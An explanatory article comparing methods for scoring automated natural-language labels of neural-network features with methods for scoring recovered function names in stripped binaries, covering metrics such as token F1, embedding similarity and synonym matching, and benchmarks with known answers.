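# Scoring natural-language labels for neural network features, with lessons from function-name recovery in decompilation

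## What feature labels and recovered function names are

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research in which one language model writes short descriptions, or labels, for the internal parts of another neural network. A typical label is a phrase such as "legal citations", attached to one of thousands or millions of components. There is no list of correct labels to check against, so researchers have devised several other ways to score them.

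Security researchers work on a similar problem. Programmers build software from functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. When an analyst examines a program without its source code, the names are usually missing, and software (now often a language model) proposes new ones. Researchers can often test such a system on programs whose original names they know, which nobody can do for the inside of a language model. Function naming is therefore a good place to check a scoring method against known answers.

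### Features and their labels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it computes long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. A neuron is one entry in such a list. A direction is a fixed way of combining many entries into one number. The word "feature" covers both, since each one's strength on a given token is a single number, called its activation.

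Researchers first tried labeling individual neurons. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and then scored its own labels. A little over 1,000 neurons received a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. This is partly because some neurons respond to text too varied for a short phrase to cover. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a page) and Korean text.

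A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a few active features out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction of a state $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation, which is never negative, and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many states:

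$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the SAE has few active features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Nothing in the formula rewards features for having an English description, so if many of them turn out to have one, that is an empirical finding.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the excerpts that activate it most strongly mention the bridge, while similar bridges and other monuments activate it more weakly. The team inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features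 by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret.

There are now far more features than people could read through. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has pages for more than 64 million of them across ten of Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the release they come from, which covers every layer of models up to 27 billion parameters, although the team behind it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

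A language model does the labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran the model under study over ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave a second model, the explainer, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. Another model, the scorer, then used this label to guess which of a new set of excerpts activate the feature. The labelling step costs about $200 per million features.

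In an example from EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, the explainer receives three excerpts in which the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most readers would label the feature "idioms", and ideally the explainer would too.

A feature's label depends partly on which excerpts the explainer is shown. One of Neuronpedia's recipes provides only the strongest-activating tokens, with 24 tokens of text around each peak, and requires a concise label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest excerpts tend to be specific but miss much of what else activates the feature. Excerpts drawn from the whole range of activation strengths can instead lead the explainer to write a label too broad to mean much.

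*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature's finished label as "a hypothesis about its behavior". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two readings of a label. On the first, the label "legal citations" means that the feature is active on all legal citations and on nothing else. On the second, it means that the feature carries the concept within the model's computation, so that changing the feature changes what the model does with legal citations.

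The text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the model can need different descriptions. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the label "full stops" would be equally accurate in either case. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma model that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though no simple description fits the text that activates it.

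### Functions and their recovered names

A compiler translates the source code people write into a binary, which contains the machine instructions a processor executes. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) describes this translation as a chain of losses. Machine code can run without function names, comments or data types. An optimising compiler also rearranges the program by copying some functions into the places that call them, merging identical code and deleting code that can never run. The compiler can attach debugging information, which records each function's name, source location and address range. Software makers typically remove it before release, leaving a stripped binary.

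A decompiler works in the opposite direction. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) outlines how traditional tools such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra decode the instructions, work out the possible paths through the program and how data moves along them, infer types, and write C-like code. These tools cannot recover names that are no longer in the file, so they print placeholders, usually built from the function's address. Function-name recovery means replacing these placeholders. *Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that the decompiler calls `sub_401B20` and that should be called `handle_options`.

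The value of a good name depends on how analysts work. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (2019) studied 16 experienced practitioners. All of them began with an overview of the program because they didn't know how it was organised. They then moved to the parts that looked promising, where 15 of the 16 skimmed for clues such as text strings and calls to known library functions, before testing specific hypotheses. A function name is another clue that analysts can use while skimming to decide whether a function deserves a closer read, and a wrong name can lead them to skip the function that matters.

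A function name can be accurate but too vague to be useful. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 153 people who reverse-engineer software. About 64% used language models to summarise functions and 23% to rename them. Respondents complained of misleading answers and of generic or superficial ones. The same team also watched 48 people at work. Those with a language model recovered at least 66% more names, comments and types, but most of the recovered items were unhelpful.

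Developers originally named these functions. Researchers who compile open-source programs and strip the binaries themselves still have the developers' names, called reference names, and can check recovered names against them. An analyst studying malware or a router's closed firmware normally has no reference names.

Even a known reference name is only one of many suitable names. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, gave 334 people programming scenarios and asked them to name things. The median chance that two of them would pick the same name was 6.9%. The study also found that most developers usually understood the names others chose, so this variety does little harm to readers, but it seriously undermines any test that requires the exact name. In a malware case in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT proposed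 names that fitted what the functions did but didn't match the source code.

### The two problems side by side

| | Feature label | Recovered function name |
|---|---|---|
| Object described | A neuron or direction in a network's internal state | A block of machine instructions |
| Evidence | Text on which the feature is active or inactive; changes in the model's output when someone alters the feature | Decompiled code, with its strings, library calls and links to other functions |
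| Who uses it | Researchers who want to know what a model represents and computes | Analysts who look for malicious behaviour or security flaws |
| Original name | Never existed | Existed, but the analyst may not have it |

The two kinds of evidence differ more than they appear to in the table. Decompiled code is a rough but readable account of everything the function does, and a patient analyst can follow it line by line. The excerpts an explainer sees are only a sample of a feature's behaviour. The rest follows from the network's weights, which nobody can read the way an analyst reads code.

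The last row matters most for scoring. A developer's name for a function records an intention. If `handle_options` contains a bug and handles the options wrongly, the name still shows what the function was for. A feature comes from an optimisation that rewarded accurate reconstruction and low activity, and no one meant it to stand for anything. A correct label therefore has to be one that predicts or explains the feature's behaviour, because there is no author's intention to compare it with. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that in synthetic experiments researchers can build in the features themselves and check whether an SAE finds them, but in a real language model they have to validate each interpretation.

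The set of features to label is not fixed in advance either. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their SAE with one million features, two in the one with four million, and eleven finer-grained ones in the one with 34 million. Some features may also have no good label. OpenAI raises the possibility that a neuron represents a concept people have no words for, in which case a low score would not be due to a flaw in the explainer.

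### The vocabulary of scoring

Much of the work on scoring starts from Paulo and colleagues' suggestion to treat the label as a yes-or-no test of whether the feature should be active on an excerpt. Two standard measures, precision and recall, then apply. Precision is the share of the label's selected excerpts where the feature is active. Recall is the share of all excerpts with the feature active that the label selects. If a label selects 20 excerpts and the feature is active on 15 of them, precision is 0.75. If the feature is active on 60 excerpts in total, recall is 15 out of 60, or 0.25.

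EleutherAI illustrates the difference between precision and recall with a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case where the feature is active but also many where it isn't, so it has high recall and low precision. The label "stop after don't" gives no false positives but misses every case after "won't", so it has high precision and low recall.

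Some methods predict how strongly a feature activates on each token, rather than just whether it does. Researchers score these predictions by correlation, usually Pearson's, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. Predictions that are always half the true activation have a correlation of 1, even though every prediction above zero is wrong.

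Other methods give each excerpt a degree of confidence. The ROC curve plots the share of active excerpts correctly flagged against the share of inactive ones wrongly flagged as the cut-off for a "yes" changes. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly drawn active excerpt receives a higher confidence than a randomly drawn inactive one. A scorer that gives the active excerpt the higher confidence in nine out of ten such pairs has an AUROC of 0.9, and guessing gives 0.5.

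A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. In the study of reverse engineers, for example, two researchers independently sorted the interview material into categories and refined the categories until their agreement reached 0.8, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Counting the letters in a label would give a perfectly reliable score, but not a valid measure of how well the label fits.

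### A running example

Suppose researchers have 10,000 excerpts of text, and a feature is active on 100 of them. All 100 are legal citations, and the other 9,900 contain none. Three explainers each propose a different label for the feature.

| Label | Active excerpts it covers (of 100) | Inactive excerpts it covers (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| "legal citations" | 100 | 0 |
| "legal text" | 100 | 300 |
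| "Supreme Court citations" | 50 | 0 |

"Legal citations" is the right label. "Legal text" is a broad label: it covers everything that activates the feature, but also 300 contracts, statutes and similar excerpts that do not. "Supreme Court citations" is a narrow label because it covers only half of the active excerpts. Any of the 9,900 inactive excerpts can serve as a counterexample when testing a label, but some are more useful than others. A contract without citations would show that "legal text" is too broad, while a recipe would not.

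The numbers are invented and simpler than real ones. Real features activate to varying degrees, including on related material, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature is an ordinary one, and Neuronpedia lists an example in Pythia-70M, a small research model. GPT-4o mini labelled that feature "references to legal citations and case law". Its activation density is 0.325%, so it is inactive on almost any text drawn at random.

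## Comparing a recovered name with the original name

The most direct way to score a recovered function name is to compare it with the one the developer chose. This requires a reliable record of which name belongs to which block of machine code, and a rule for how close two names are.

### Building the answer key

Researchers compile source code with debugging information and then strip a copy. A decompiler processes the stripped copy, and a script uses the address ranges in the debugging information to match each decompiled function to its original name. The language model under test should receive only code from the stripped copy. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026), a large benchmark for this task, warns against decompiling the version with debugging information and hiding the names afterwards. The decompiler would then reconstruct data structures that an analyst could not normally see,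 which would make the test too easy.

Matching gets harder when the compiler optimises the program, because some functions no longer exist as separate blocks and others have their instructions scattered over several address ranges. Koller and Schmidt built the REFORGE benchmark to measure these losses. They wrote 15 small C programs, compiled each at four optimisation levels, and recorded why any function failed to match. A reliable match had to pass eight checks, including exactly one candidate in the source code, an address overlap of at least 95%, and decompiled code without fatal warnings.

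The share of eligible functions that passed all eight checks fell from 87.2% at the lowest optimisation level to 74.2%, 68.7% and 65.9% at successively higher levels. Most failures at the lower levels came from code in shared header files, which produced several candidates for one function. Fragmented address ranges caused more of the failures at the higher levels. The number of functions available for testing also fell, from 220 to 132.

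Fifteen purpose-written programs are a small sample, but real projects lose functions too. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* used 12 well-known open-source projects, including OpenSSL and Redis. For one common processor type, its matching step found 93,348 functions without optimisation and 43,504 at the highest optimisation level.

These losses can make average scores misleading when compared across optimisation levels, because the averages cover different functions. A lower average doesn't necessarily mean that optimised code is harder to name. Koller and Schmidt therefore compared each function with itself, using only functions available at both the lowest and the highest level. (They tracked functions by where the source code declares them, because identifiers based on debugging information changed for about 86% of functions between the two lowest levels.)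 Depending on the model, the mean token F1 changed by between −0.006 and +0.033, with no robust evidence of a decline. The apparent decline in the plain averages came mostly from the change in which functions were included, a form of survivorship bias. The surviving functions were simpler, which one might expect to raise the average. Short functions may also contain fewer clues, but this is a guess.

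Even a perfect match recovers only the name the developer wrote. For *In Nomine Function* (2019), Artuso, Di Luna and colleagues assembled nearly nine million named functions from Ubuntu packages, and explicitly assumed that programmers name functions sensibly. Many names also contained words that only identify the software, such as "gsl" in the GNU Scientific Library. To remove these, the team set a threshold of 500 packages for keeping a word, which left a vocabulary of 1,064 words.

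Limiting names to a fixed vocabulary removes specific words that an analyst would want. *BLens* (Benoit, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a function-naming system, used a vocabulary of 1,024 words, which reduced the original name `removeFromEdited` to `remove_from` and `dtwstime` to `time`. An older system, SymLM, therefore received a perfect score for proposing `time` for `dtwstime`.

### Measuring how close two names are

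Exact match is the strictest rule. Koller and Schmidt ignored capitalization and separators, so `getUserName` and `get_user_name` counted as the same name. They tested seven language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The models' first choices matched the original name in 1.9% to 7.1% of cases. These rates are low, but Feitelson and colleagues found that developers also seldom choose the same name as each other.

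Token F1 gives partial credit. The scorer splits both names into words and computes precision $P$ and recall $R$, counting words instead of excerpts. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is `getUserMessage` and the model predicts `get_message`. Both predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 1. The prediction contains two of the three reference words, so recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8. If the reference is `get_user_name` and the model predicts only `get`, precision is still 1, but recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.5.

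The seven models in REFORGE had mean token F1 scores of about 0.18 to 0.29. The median was zero, so more than half of the first-choice names shared no word with the original. Some of these were still good names. For a function called `mat_multiply`, one model proposed "matrix multiplication", which has a token F1 of zero because "mat" and "matrix" count as different words, as do "multiply" and "multiplication".

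Two F1 scores may not be comparable, partly because they may be calculated with different rules for repeated words. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* states that repetition is ignored, but a worked example gives `get_user_message_set_user_message` a precision of 83% against `getUserMessage`. This counts repeats, with five of the six words correct. Without repeats, three of the four words would be correct, for a precision of 75%.

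Scores also depend on how results are averaged. Benoit and colleagues add up the correct, wrong and missing words over all functions before they calculate precision and recall. A tool can then gain precision by leaving out doubtful words, though it loses some recall. Letting their system stop at low confidence raised precision from 0.436 to 0.667 and F1 from 0.404 to 0.445, while recall fell from 0.377 to 0.334. This trade-off is reasonable for analysts, who may need a long time to discover that a name is wrong.

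The choice of test programs can change the score even more. With the same F1 rule, the main BLens system scored 0.772 when test files could come from the same projects as training files. It scored 0.460 on unseen projects, and 0.294 after the team also removed code shared between projects.

Scoring by character overlap gives credit to names that differ from the original in abbreviations or word endings. One version, character-level ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of letters that occurs in both names in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the original name is "matmultiply" and the proposed name is "matrixmultiplication", this sequence has ten letters. It covers 10 of the 20 proposed letters and 10 of the 11 original letters, for an F1 of 0.65. Su, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Code Foundation Models are Transferable Binary Analysis Knowledge Bases*, scored the same set of GPT-3.5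 names by several rules. The names received 17.2 out of 100 on a token F1 and 45.1 on character-level ROUGE-L. Both scores are hard to interpret without knowing what wrong names would receive.

The table applies token F1 and the letter-based F1 to a few pairs.

| Reference name | Proposed name | Token F1 | Letter F1 | Would it help an analyst? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `getUserMessage` | `get_message` | 0.80 | 0.83 | Yes, though it is less specific |
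| `get_user_name` | `get` | 0.50 | 0.43 | Hardly |
| `mat_multiply` | `matrix_multiplication` | 0.00 | 0.65 | Yes |
| `set_size` | `get_size` | 0.50 | 0.86 | No, it describes the opposite operation |
| `get_config` | `get` | 0.67 | 0.50 | Hardly |
| `get_config` | `key_file_dump` | 0.00 | 0.30 | Yes |

The last pair comes from a case study by Benoit and colleagues. The function returns a configuration in a format called a key file, and they judged `key_file_dump` to be more precise than the developer's name. Under both rules, `key_file_dump` still scores lower than the single word `get`.

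Some measures borrowed from machine translation work badly on names because names are short. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, and many names have fewer than four words. One smoothed version adjusts the counts to avoid zeros. In the same case study, it gave `shell` a score of 0.841 against `execute`, which shares no words with it. `shell` is a fair name because the function runs a shell script, but BLEU compares only the words in the names, not what the function does. The same measure gave the plainly wrong `string_at` a score of 0.639.

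Another approach counts synonyms as matches. SymLM's scoring rule uses CodeWordNet, a resource that relates words programmers use in similar ways, such as "initialize" and "create". Won and colleagues adopted this rule for REBENCH. They split each name into words, look for an identical or related word in the other name, and calculate precision, recall and F1 from the matches. Under this rule, `calc_sum` can match `compute_total`, a pair that plain token F1 would score as zero.

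When Won and colleagues removed CodeWordNet, scores dropped sharply, and they concluded that fair evaluation needs it. The drop alone is weak evidence, because any looser rule, even a bad one, raises scores. A better test would check whether the synonyms raise the scores of suitable names more than those of unsuitable ones. Benoit and colleagues object that someone has to validate the synonyms by hand, and that words interchangeable in one program may not be in another.

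Embedding similarity doesn't need a synonym list. An embedding model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and it turns each name into one of these long lists. The scorer treats the two lists as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Koller and Schmidt used this method to rescore all 4,837 of their predictions and also measured how similar randomly paired names were.

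The random pairs had a mean cosine of 0.53, and 5% of them scored above 0.65, so with this embedding model a cosine of 0.6 could easily come from two unrelated names. The measure separated matched pairs from mismatched ones with an AUROC of 0.78, which means a mismatched pair would score higher than a matched one about 22% of the time. CodeBERT, a model made for code, did worse, with an AUROC of 0.64.

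Random pairs provide a baseline for interpreting these scores. Among the predictions with a token F1 of zero, 19.3% scored above the level that only 5% of random pairs exceed. Koller and Schmidt subtract the 5% expected by chance and estimate that about one in seven of these zeros was a suitable name that token F1 missed, or about 8% of all predictions. Most of the zeros were therefore real failures. The two measures also ranked the seven models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Token F1 may be good enough for deciding which model is better on average, even though it is unreliable for a single name.

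Training an embedding on identifiers does not remove the problem. VarCLR, which is designed for variable names, recognised some paraphrases in the case study by Benoit and colleagues. For example, it scored `text_delete` at 0.696 against `remove_from`, although their token F1 was zero. But for `eval_back_cmd`, a function that runs a command through a pipe, it scored the irrelevant name `next_window` at 0.408 and the useful name `pipe` at only 0.336.

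### How vague names score

A vague name earns partial credit under token F1 whenever its few words are correct, which is easy when those words are common. In *XFL*, Patrick-Evans, Dannehl and Kinder (2021) counted more than 36,000 uses of "get" and 20,000 of "set" in their function names, while 73% of complete names occurred only once. When they tested their system on names that had not appeared in training, F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.24, and the words the system still commonly recovered included "get", "set", "new" and "free". Some of the remaining credit therefore came from words that give little information about what a particular function does.

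However, guessing common words blindly scores poorly. Artuso and colleagues tried a baseline that picked words at random in proportion to their frequency in the training data. Its F1 was 0.008, against 0.199 for their best model on the same functions. A system has to recognise that a function retrieves something to get credit for "get". But if it predicts only "get" for `get_user_name`, it still receives an F1 of 0.5.

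Synonym matching can make this worse. Won and colleagues give an example in which the reference is `extract_trim_name` and the proposal is `get_file_name`. "Name" matches exactly, and "get" counts as a synonym of "extract", so a general verb receives full credit for a more specific one. They report a precision of 1, a recall of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.8. But "file" has no counterpart in the reference, so by the usual definition it is a false positive, which lowers both precision and F1 to 0.67. Proposing only `get` would give an F1 of 0.5 with synonym matching and zero without it.

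With VarCLR, even an empty name can score well. Benoit and colleagues explain that the empty string lies near the centre of the embedding space, so it is fairly close to everything. Against `execute`, an empty answer scored 0.564, while `shell` scored 0.521. Against `get_config`, an empty answer scored 0.417, nearly the same as `key_file_dump` at 0.427. Averages over thousands of functions would hide this unless the researchers also reported how often each system returned no name.

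One remedy is to make rare words count for more. Patrick-Evans and colleagues did this when they trained their system. In their method a correct word has the weight

$$w = 1 + C\,(n+B)^{-A}, \qquad C = (\ln N - 1)(B+1)^A$$

where $n$ is the number of functions whose names contain the word and $N$ is the total number of functions. They set $A$ to 0.5 and $B$ to 0.425. On a dataset of their size, a correct "get" has a weight of about 1.1, and a word that appears in only ten names has a weight between five and six. Their final evaluation still counted every correct word equally.

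A scoring rule could likewise give rarer words more weight. If "get" had a weight of 1 and "user" and "name" had weights of 3 each, then `get` alone would recover one seventh of `get_user_name` by weight, and its F1 would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. But rarity is only a rough guide to usefulness. "Gsl", for example, is rare across packages but doesn't describe what a function does.

### Features have no original label

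These measures would be unreliable for feature labels even if someone knew the right label. In the running example, the right label is "legal citations". The broad label "legal text" shares a word with it and has a token F1 of 0.5, although it also covers 300 excerpts on which the feature is inactive. "References to case law" is close in meaning to the right label but scores zero because it shares no words with it. Embeddings would help with the paraphrase, but "legal text" is also close in meaning to the right label, and a high cosine similarity would not reveal its 300 false positives.

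In practice there is no known correct label for a neuron, so a label can only be compared with another label. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, compared labels to find a better way of showing a neuron's activations to an explainer. They had GPT-3.5 label 3,880 GPT-2 neurons with each of five prompts, then measured the cosine similarity between its labels and those GPT-4 had written for OpenAI's earlier project. They acknowledged that GPT-4's labels are not the truth, but reasoned that GPT-4 was the stronger explainer, so a label closer to its label was probably better. For most of the comparison, they chose neurons whose GPT-4 labels had already scored well on a separate test of how well a label predicts activations.

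Some evidence supports this reasoning. OpenAI's original prompt had the lowest average similarity, 0.847, and the two best new prompts reached 0.880. When five of the researchers rated labels without knowing which prompt had produced them, they also ranked the original prompt last and the same two new prompts first. Similarity to a stronger model's labels can apparently help identify a bad prompt for a weaker model, but it cannot show that an explainer has surpassed GPT-4, because a label better than GPT-4's would lose points for being different.

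The individual scores are harder to interpret. On randomly chosen neurons, for which OpenAI had found most GPT-4 labels to be poor, the average similarity for each prompt was between 0.82 and 0.85. Lee and colleagues also tried the prompts on 19 artificial neurons with known correct labels, and the average similarity of GPT-3.5's labels to the correct ones was 0.84 to 0.85. A score of 0.84 can therefore mean that a label is close to a correct label or to a poor one. A random-pair baseline like REFORGE's would be just as useful here, but REFORGE's value of 0.53 doesn't apply because Lee and colleagues used a different embedding model.

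Selection effects occur in neuron labelling as well as in function naming. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 to label neurons and tested how well the labels predicted activations. OpenAI's original prompt did best on neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's project. But OpenAI had obtained those scores with the same prompt and GPT-4, so choosing high-scoring neurons favoured those on which that prompt happened to work. The prompt had no advantage on randomly chosen neurons.

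Comparing each item with itself, as REFORGE does, is easy when several explainers label the same features. It is much harder across two SAEs because their features may not correspond. A larger SAE can have several features where a smaller one has only one, as Templeton and colleagues saw with San Francisco, and there is no source file to show which is the original.

The two fields differ most in where the reference comes from. A developer names a function with knowledge of its purpose and its source code. A model that sees only stripped code has different evidence, so if it arrives at the same specific name, the two are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Two explainers of a neural network feature usually have much the same evidence. Lee and colleagues compared labels from two GPT models and used the same worked examples as OpenAI in every prompt. If a feature is active on all legal citations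 but its strongest excerpts all cite the Supreme Court, both explainers may write "Supreme Court citations" and agree perfectly on a label that misses half of the active excerpts.

Suppose two explainers label 100 features from the same excerpts, and for 30 features the excerpts are misleading and both explainers write the same wrong label. On the other 70, each explainer is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, and when both are wrong their labels differ. They will then agree on about 87 features but be right on only 57 of those. A third explainer with the same excerpts would write the same wrong labels for the 30 features, so a unanimous vote would not catch those errors.

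The 30% is invented, but models do tend to struggle with the same functions. Koller and Schmidt measured how much the seven models in REFORGE, which came from several companies, agreed on which functions were easy or hard to name. Agreement was 0.66 for one group of functions and 0.77 for the other, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). This makes it unsafe to treat the models' answers as independent evidence, though it does not show that they proposed the same wrong names.

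Disagreement between explainers is still worth checking. If one labels a feature "legal citations" and another labels it "recipes", at least one label is wrong or incomplete, and a researcher can reread the excerpts to find out which.

Researchers can also test a reference-free score on functions with known names by checking whether it chooses well. Koller and Schmidt ran one such test, in which each model had proposed three names per function and a simple rule chose the one that shared the most letters with the meaningful words left in the decompiled code. The rule raised token F1 for 3.3% of functions and lowered it for 4.9%, so it did slightly worse than keeping the model's first choice. Stripped functions had a median of two such words, and in 69% of cases the rule could not distinguish between the candidates.

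## Test cases in which the right label is known

Researchers test function-name recovery by hiding a function's original name. A real neural network feature never had a name, so to test a labelling method they can choose a label first, build something that behaves like a matching feature, and then hide the label.

Researchers can use such test cases to check whether explainers find the planted label. They can also use them to test scoring methods. A valid score should rank the planted label above wrong ones, which researchers can check only if they know which label is right. If a score fails this test, there is little reason to trust it on real features, where nobody would notice the mistake.

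### Testing explainers

OpenAI made a small set of test cases, called neuron puzzles, for its neuron-labelling project. For each puzzle, the team hand-designed a pattern of activations on text to fit a particular description. The explainer receives the text and the activations, as it would for a real neuron, and has to infer the description.

Lee and colleagues tried their five prompts on 19 artificial neurons called neuron puzzles. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the prompts' average embedding similarities all fell between 0.856 and 0.866, each with a standard error of about 0.005, so the puzzles could barely separate the prompts.

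People who rated labels for real neurons saw much larger differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave GPT-3.5's labels an average of 3.5 with OpenAI's original prompt and 4.3 with the best new one. On the puzzles, the same two prompts differed by 0.008. Puzzles and real neurons are different tasks, but much of the contrast is probably due to the puzzle grading, which compares labels too coarsely with the known right ones.

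Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, graded labels by what they predict instead of how they are worded. They built 2,275 functions with known behaviour. Most do arithmetic or manipulate strings, but 200 imitate neurons. Each of these has a hidden concept, such as "road transport". When it receives a word, a language model called Vicuna-13B has to answer 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The activation is

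$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities Vicuna assigns to the two answers.

The explainer can send the function any words and read the activations it returns. In one run with GPT-4 as the explainer, the function returned 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle" and 0.001 for "airplane". After testing other vehicles, GPT-4 labeled the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles.

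To grade such an answer, a second model reads it and has to pick which of three words fits the description. Only one of the three belongs to the hidden concept. Each function has ten of these questions, and guessing would get a third of them right. The table gives the scores on the functions that imitate neurons, for explainers that chose their own words, those that received ten fixed words (two related to the concept and eight unrelated), and those that received the ten words and could then try more.

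| Explainer | Own words | Ten given words | Given words, then own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

These models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what current explainers can do, but they still show where these models had difficulty. Explainers that chose their own words tended to begin with simple ones like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Giving GPT-4 two related words raised its score from 0.56 to 0.89, so its main difficulty was finding inputs that activated the function, not describing them. The usual labelling pipelines for real features avoid this difficulty by starting with excerpts that activate the feature.

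The planted labels are not perfect either. On average, the functions gave 0.85 to words people had associated with the concept and 0.08 to words associated with other concepts. But the "hiking" function gave its own words only 0.38 on average, and the one for "the relationship of an element to its class" gave 0.71 to unrelated words. A planted label records what someone intended the function to do, which may differ from what it does, just as a function's name may not match its behavior if the code has a bug. An explainer could therefore score lower for accurately describing what the "hiking" function does.

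### Testing the grader

Schwettmann and colleagues also tested their grading method by giving the grader the true descriptions instead of an explainer's, so a perfect grader would answer every question correctly. On the functions that imitate neurons, GPT-4 got 96.4% right and an unmodified Vicuna only 39%, barely above chance. A version of Vicuna that they trained for the task reached 98.1%, and they used it for the benchmark. But its training questions came from the true descriptions of the same functions, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity with those descriptions.

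The better evidence comes from comparing the trained grader with people. Three crowd workers answered each of the same questions for a sample of 25 functions, using descriptions that GPT-4 had written. Their scores per function had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the grader's, so the workers and the grader largely agreed on which descriptions were good, at least as measured by these questions.

A vague description is often enough to answer a question correctly, because the two wrong options are drawn at random from other functions. In the running example, suppose each question offered one legal citation and two excerpts drawn at random from the 9,900 inactive ones. "Legal citations" would always identify the citation. "Legal text" would do so about 97% of the time, because only 300 of the inactive excerpts are legal documents. In a test of ten such questions, there is a 54% chance that none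 of the wrong options is a legal document, in which case the two labels get the same score.

FIND contains an example of this leniency. Some of its functions have exceptions, such as one that maps countries to their capitals but returns "undefined" for those in South America. GPT-4 almost always missed the exception, yet its descriptions scored slightly higher on these functions than on the ones without exceptions. Only two of the ten questions tested the exception. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest adding more such questions, which would help, but only because they know where the exception is.

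They also had GPT-4 compare the explainer's description with the true one. This was no better, since GPT-4 judged "transportation" and "road transportation" to be the same. Grading a true description shows only that the right label scores well. A test of validity also needs wrong labels that are close to the right one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) is mainly about such tests of scoring methods.

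### Networks built from known programs

FIND's functions have labels, but they are not parts of a network that computes something. Compiled transformers come closer to providing labeled parts of such a network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each variable in the program gets its own directions in the network's internal state.

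One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network has an internal state of 14 numbers. Twelve represent the input, one is a variable called `is_x`, and one is the answer. The right label for the `is_x` direction is therefore "the current token is x". A researcher could hide the variable's name and ask an explainer to recover it, as is done with function names in a stripped binary.

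Compiled weights, however, look very different from learned ones, because most are zero and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to do the same computation with a smaller internal state. The "x" program still worked when its internal state was reduced from 14 numbers to six. A number-sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its internal states no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. The network apparently stored each token's target position as a single number instead of a separate direction for each possible position. For this network, the compiler's record of what each direction meant no longer provided exactly correct labels.

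Function naming has the same trade-off between realism and a reliable answer key when compilers optimise programs.

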